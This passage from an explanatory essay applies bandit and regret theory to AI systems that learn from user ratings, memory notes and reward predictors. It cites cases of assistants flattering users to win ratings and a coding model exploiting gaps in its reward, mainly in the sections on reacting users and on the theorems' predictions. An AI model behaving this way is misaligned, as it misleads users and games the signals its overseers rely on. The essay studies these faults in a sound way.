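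This predictor evaluated research proposals, so its rate of decline doesn't apply to predictions of users' ratings. But a reward model trained on ratings of old answers has the same problem once training changes the answers. Collecting new feedback every few hours, as Cursor does, is one way to limit the problem.

With the same number of real experiments, the researchers also got a larger average gain by checking the most highly rated proposals (17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text) than by checking proposals at random (10.8). Random checks can miss the errors that training is about to reinforce.

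### Learning without changing the model

A system can also learn while its model's weights stay frozen. After each task in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), the model writes a short rule about what to do or avoid in that situation, and it can search these rules during later tasks.

They tested this with Mistral Large on 97 simulated banking requests. The model attempted each request four times and could search about 700 policy documents. When it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, its overall success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate was 2.6 times as high. With these corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 25% to 40%.

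The memory method needs no posterior or numerical model of rewards. It stores its rules in plain language, so a person can find and delete a bad one, which is much harder after training has changed the weights. But it depends even more on accurate feedback. The verdicts in this test had no errors, because a program compared the final database with the right answer. With success-or-failure feedback, the model marks a failed approach as one to avoid, so a single false verdict could discourage a good approach for a long time, much as active arm elimination permanently drops a good arm after a bad start.

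The evidence for learning is also narrower than the multiples suggest. The model attempted the same 97 requests each time, so a correction from one attempt gave it the answer to the next. Even with these corrections, it failed to solve 62 of the 84 requests that it had never solved without memory. Tablan and colleagues also showed that each model benefited from reading the other's notes, but they again tested this on the requests that had produced those notes. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

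### Users who react

Bandit theorems usually assume that an action affects only the reward in the current round. In the table that Cai and colleagues use, each entry depends only on the action and the round, so the table can't represent a user whose feedback depends on last week's answer. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner's past choices don't affect which users arrive or what they ask.

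Treating a whole conversation as one action accounts for users' reactions within it, but not for its effect on later conversations when they come back. Algorithms that tolerate arbitrary changes in reward don't solve this problem. Suppose an assistant always flatters its users, and they gradually lose trust in it until flattering answers score 0.5 and accurate ones would score 0.4. In every round, flattery still scores higher than an accurate answer would have with the same distrustful users, so regret is zero. But if the assistant had been accurate from the start, its answers would have kept scoring 0.7. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this loss, because it compares actions within the history that the learner created.

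This assumption has the least direct evidence. The simulated users in most experiments follow fixed instructions, and a company would need months of controlled comparisons to measure how its assistant changes people.

### The five assumptions compared

| Assumption | Does a large model meet it? | Evidence | Fault to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | No, though a good sequence model can come close on simple problems | Lower temperatures beat the prescribed posterior for van der Vaart and colleagues; a trained network nearly matched exact sampling for Cai and colleagues | Exploration that stops too soon or never stops |
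| Model contains or nearly contains the truth | Probably not, and nobody can measure the error directly | The usual noise assumption failed in all 19 environments | Confidence in a wrong ranking |
| Small C | Not if the reward predictor stays fixed or users share a bias | Sign agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.43 for Lin and colleagues | Behaviour that scores well without being good |
| Free exploration | Rarely | Early models explored poorly unaided; real trials can be costly or harmful | Sticking with an early success |
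| Environment that doesn't react | Not with returning users | Little direct measurement | Low regret while users become worse off |

### Guarantees for small choices, warnings for large ones

A company can still get a regret guarantee by making the learning problem smaller. Suppose it freezes ten versions of its assistant and lets Tsallis-INF choose one for each interaction. Each version may have billions of weights, but the learner has only ten arms. Over a million interactions, its regret is at most about 12,650, or 0.013 per interaction, whatever ratings users give. The company could test each version before release, and false ratings could not produce behaviour that wasn't already in one of the ten. But the guarantee is about ratings, so it doesn't help if users overrate flattery, and the learner can't find an eleventh version better than all ten.

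For a model that changes its own weights, the theorems are more useful as a guide to likely faults. They correctly suggest that a bias shared by users won't average out, as with GPT-4o's flattery, that a learner will exploit outcomes its reward fails to penalise, as Cursor's Composer did, and that a few false successes at the start can trap it, as happened to Kongsilp's models. These matches are limited evidence for the theorems, because nobody used them to predict the faults in advance, and a theory with so many ways to fail could fit almost any fault after the fact. But the theorems also help in choosing a remedy. More data corrects a wrong prior but not a shared bias. More exploration frees a learner that is stuck on an early success, but not one whose best-fitting model ranks the actions wrongly.

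The theorems are least helpful for predicting timing. Lin and colleagues ran up to 240 real experiments at each checkpoint and found that a fixed reward predictor fell below chance after step 64. The theorems give no reason to expect this after step 64 rather than after step 6 or step 6,000.
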